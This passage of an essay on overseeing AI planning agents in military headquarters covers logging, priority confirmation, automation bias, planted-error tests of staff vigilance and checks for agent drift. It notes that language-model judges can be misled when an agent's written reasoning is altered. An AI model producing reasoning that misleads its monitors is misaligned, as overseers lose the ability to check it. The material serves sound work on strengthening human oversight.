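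The record should also cover agents' memories and their messages to one another. Even then, according to Richard and colleagues, investigators can tell from a log which memories and tools an agent used before its behaviour changed, but not which of them caused the change. To find the cause, investigators can replay the recorded case with one item altered and see whether the agent behaves differently.

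During an operation, a commander needs to know which agents have her current priorities. When she withdraws a priority, copies of it may remain in agents' notes and summaries. Each agent should confirm that it has the updated priorities, and her screen should list those that have not confirmed. If eight agents confirm within a minute and a ninth has lost its link, she knows that part of her force may still be following the old intent.

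Most of this logging is automatic, but officers have to write down their reasons themselves, so the system should prompt them only when they change a priority or reject a recommendation. Writing reasons for forty such decisions in a shift, at 30 seconds each, would take 20 minutes. The log also needs strong protection, because an enemy who read it would learn which flank the commander has chosen to leave weak.

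### Planning without the tool

The 101st Airborne officers used their AI tools in a connected, unclassified training environment and warn that cloud-based models may be unavailable in combat. They advise brigades to find out which tools work over poor connections and to rehearse planning without any of them. The system can help by saving a printable copy of the priority statement, the current plan and the open decisions every half hour.

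Wilcox and Metcalf say staffs should set an AI planning tool aside, even when it works, as soon as it starts to weaken their understanding of the plan. Officers may find it hard to notice this in themselves. A chief of staff could check by asking a planner, away from the screen, to explain a specific choice, such as why a convoy is taking the longer road, and what would change it.

If one training exercise in four excludes AI tools, the staff gets less practice with the equipment it will normally use. But the brigade learns how quickly and how well its people plan unaided, which it needs to know to judge whether the tools help.

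### Who should go first

Wilcox and Metcalf want people to think about a problem before they consult the AI, because a flawed machine plan had anchored a team at the Army War College. Many students at the Marine college barely used the tool, so Chapa and Cantu want planning teams to include AI output at set checkpoints, such as the initial mission analysis, the comparison of courses of action and the risk assessment.

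The War College organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the outset, so delay alone did not prevent the anchoring. Wilcox and Metcalf do not mention the players writing down their own plan before turning to the model. A written ranking would have given the players something to compare with the model's answer.

Experiments give some support for making people commit to a view before they see the AI's advice. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), people who had to attempt brain-teasers alone before getting AI help did better than people who had help from the start. But the AI's answers were always helpful, so the experiment could not test whether the first attempt protects people from bad advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research in which forcing functions of this kind reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in one-off decisions. It also cites a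 study in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias when 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases.

Experts who have formed their own view may still give an AI's answer a lot of weight. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples moved about halfway towards the AI's figure on average, and time pressure strengthened the effect. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the pathologist. The same shift would be harder to justify for a commander's priorities, because the AI's output is not a better guide than her own judgment to which losses she is willing to accept.

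The best time to start using the model also depends on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people wrote essays based on a set of documents. When they had enough time, those who worked alone first and used the model later did best among the people with access to it. Under time pressure, people who had the model from the start wrote the best essays.

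In medicine, the order may matter less. *From Tool to Teammate* compared AI as a first and as a second opinion in a trial with 70 clinicians. Diagnostic scores were 9.9 percentage points higher than with conventional resources when the AI's opinion came first, and 6.8 points higher when it came second. This difference between the two orders was not statistically significant.

The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that when the AI gave its opinion after the doctor, it often mirrored the doctor's thinking despite instructions to reason independently. A headquarters that wants an independent second opinion should therefore use a copy of the model that has not seen the commander's ranking.

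When planning takes hours, the commander should write her ranking before she sees any AI proposal, and the staff should then consult the AI at Chapa and Cantu's checkpoints. Ten minutes of writing is less than one percent of the 101st Airborne brigade's 23-hour planning cycle. The AI can go first when the task is to extract deadlines from a long order, or when an officer has to work quickly in an unfamiliar field and an expert will check the result. If the commander has only a minute to decide, she cannot follow either routine and has to use her earlier priority statement as her first view.

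### Testing whether the commander's authority is real

A headquarters could meet all of these requirements and still approve whatever the software proposes. Existing military tests might not reveal this. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices, mainly from American, British and NATO documents, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They found that the largest gap was in human supervision, but did not assess methods for closing it. Until there are criteria for supervision, they argue, a promise of human oversight shows only that an operator is present, not that the operator supervises the system. They did not test any agents, and secret programmes may do better.

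One direct test is to plant a wrong priority during an exercise and see whether anyone notices. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) offers a model for designing the test. Students received eight AI suggestions on their writing, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One group had to justify each decision to accept or reject a suggestion, a second only had to decide, and a third could accept all the suggestions at once.

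A headquarters could likewise give its staff ten sound plans and ten that swap the priority of two aims. The swap should be consistent throughout each plan, as the planted mistakes were in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment. Otherwise officers might notice a contradiction between two paragraphs without recognizing that the priorities are wrong. Testers should count false alarms as well as detections, because a staff that rejects every plan would catch every planted error.

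A single exercise will give only a rough estimate. If the staff catches six of the ten wrong plans, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 83 percent. Testers should also vary where they plant the error. Officers have more chances to catch an error planted during mission analysis than one planted in the final order, but they also have more time to accept it as fact.

Testers should also change the commander's intent and check whether the plan changes to match. They have to change one thing at a time because, as Richard and colleagues point out, an agent that reorders its aims after new intelligence looks the same to an observer as one that has misread the intent.

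| Commander's intent | Intelligence | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Plans differ only by the normal variation between runs |
| Reworded with the same meaning | Unchanged | Plans differ no more than that |
| New first priority | Unchanged | Plans follow the new priority |
| Unchanged | New | Plans may change, but still serve the same ranking |

Each case needs many runs. Suppose a planner sends the convoy over the south bridge in 14 of 20 runs when the commander puts speed first, and in 11 of 20 after she puts the residents' safety first. A difference of three could easily be chance, so the test provides no good evidence that her intent affects the route. If the planner used the bridge in only 2 runs after the change, her intent would clearly be affecting the route. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs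 for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

Language models may be unreliable judges of whether a plan follows the intent. According to research that Richard and colleagues cite, such judges can change their verdicts when somebody rewords the scoring instructions. Altering an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions also raised the judges' rate of false positives by up to 90 percent. Testers should therefore score the route the convoy takes and the number of drones over the road, not the agent's explanation.

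An override rate alone does not show how well staff check a system's recommendations, because it falls both when the system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. Suppose two headquarters each reject five of 100 recommendations. The first received five bad recommendations and rejected all of them. The second received 20 bad ones but rejected only one of them, along with four good ones.

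Testers can avoid this problem by separating sound recommendations from flawed ones. A sound recommendation on priorities matches a ranking the commander wrote beforehand. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* similarly separated correct from incorrect first opinions, which four radiologists reviewed after receiving them from an AI or a colleague. The radiologists' odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI went first, probably because the AI made more mistakes. Frequent corrections therefore don't show that people and a machine work well together.

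Benk and Miller's method can also show whether a staff has become less careful. Let *H* be the share of sound plans that officers approve, and *F* the share of flawed plans they approve. The function Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean.

Ability to distinguish the plans: d′ = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

Standard of evidence: c = −½ × [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

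Suppose officers approve 84 percent of sound plans and 16 percent of flawed ones at the start of a long exercise. The Z values are about 1 and −1, so their ability to distinguish the plans (d′) is 2 and their bias for or against approval (c) is 0. Three weeks later they approve 93 percent of sound plans and 31 percent of flawed ones, which gives Z values of about 1.5 and −0.5. They distinguish the plans as well as before, since d′ is still 2, but c has fallen to −0.5 and they approve flawed plans nearly twice as often. More training in spotting flaws may do little, but slowing the pace or requiring a reason for each approval might help.

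Test results also go out of date. An agent that keeps memories may behave differently a month later even if nobody has updated its software. Testers can keep a frozen copy of the approved version, run it and the current agent on the same recent cases, and compare the results. The headquarters should repeat the tests whenever the model, its tools or the supplier's instructions change. It should also set an expiry date for each approval and name the person who decides what the agents may do after that date.
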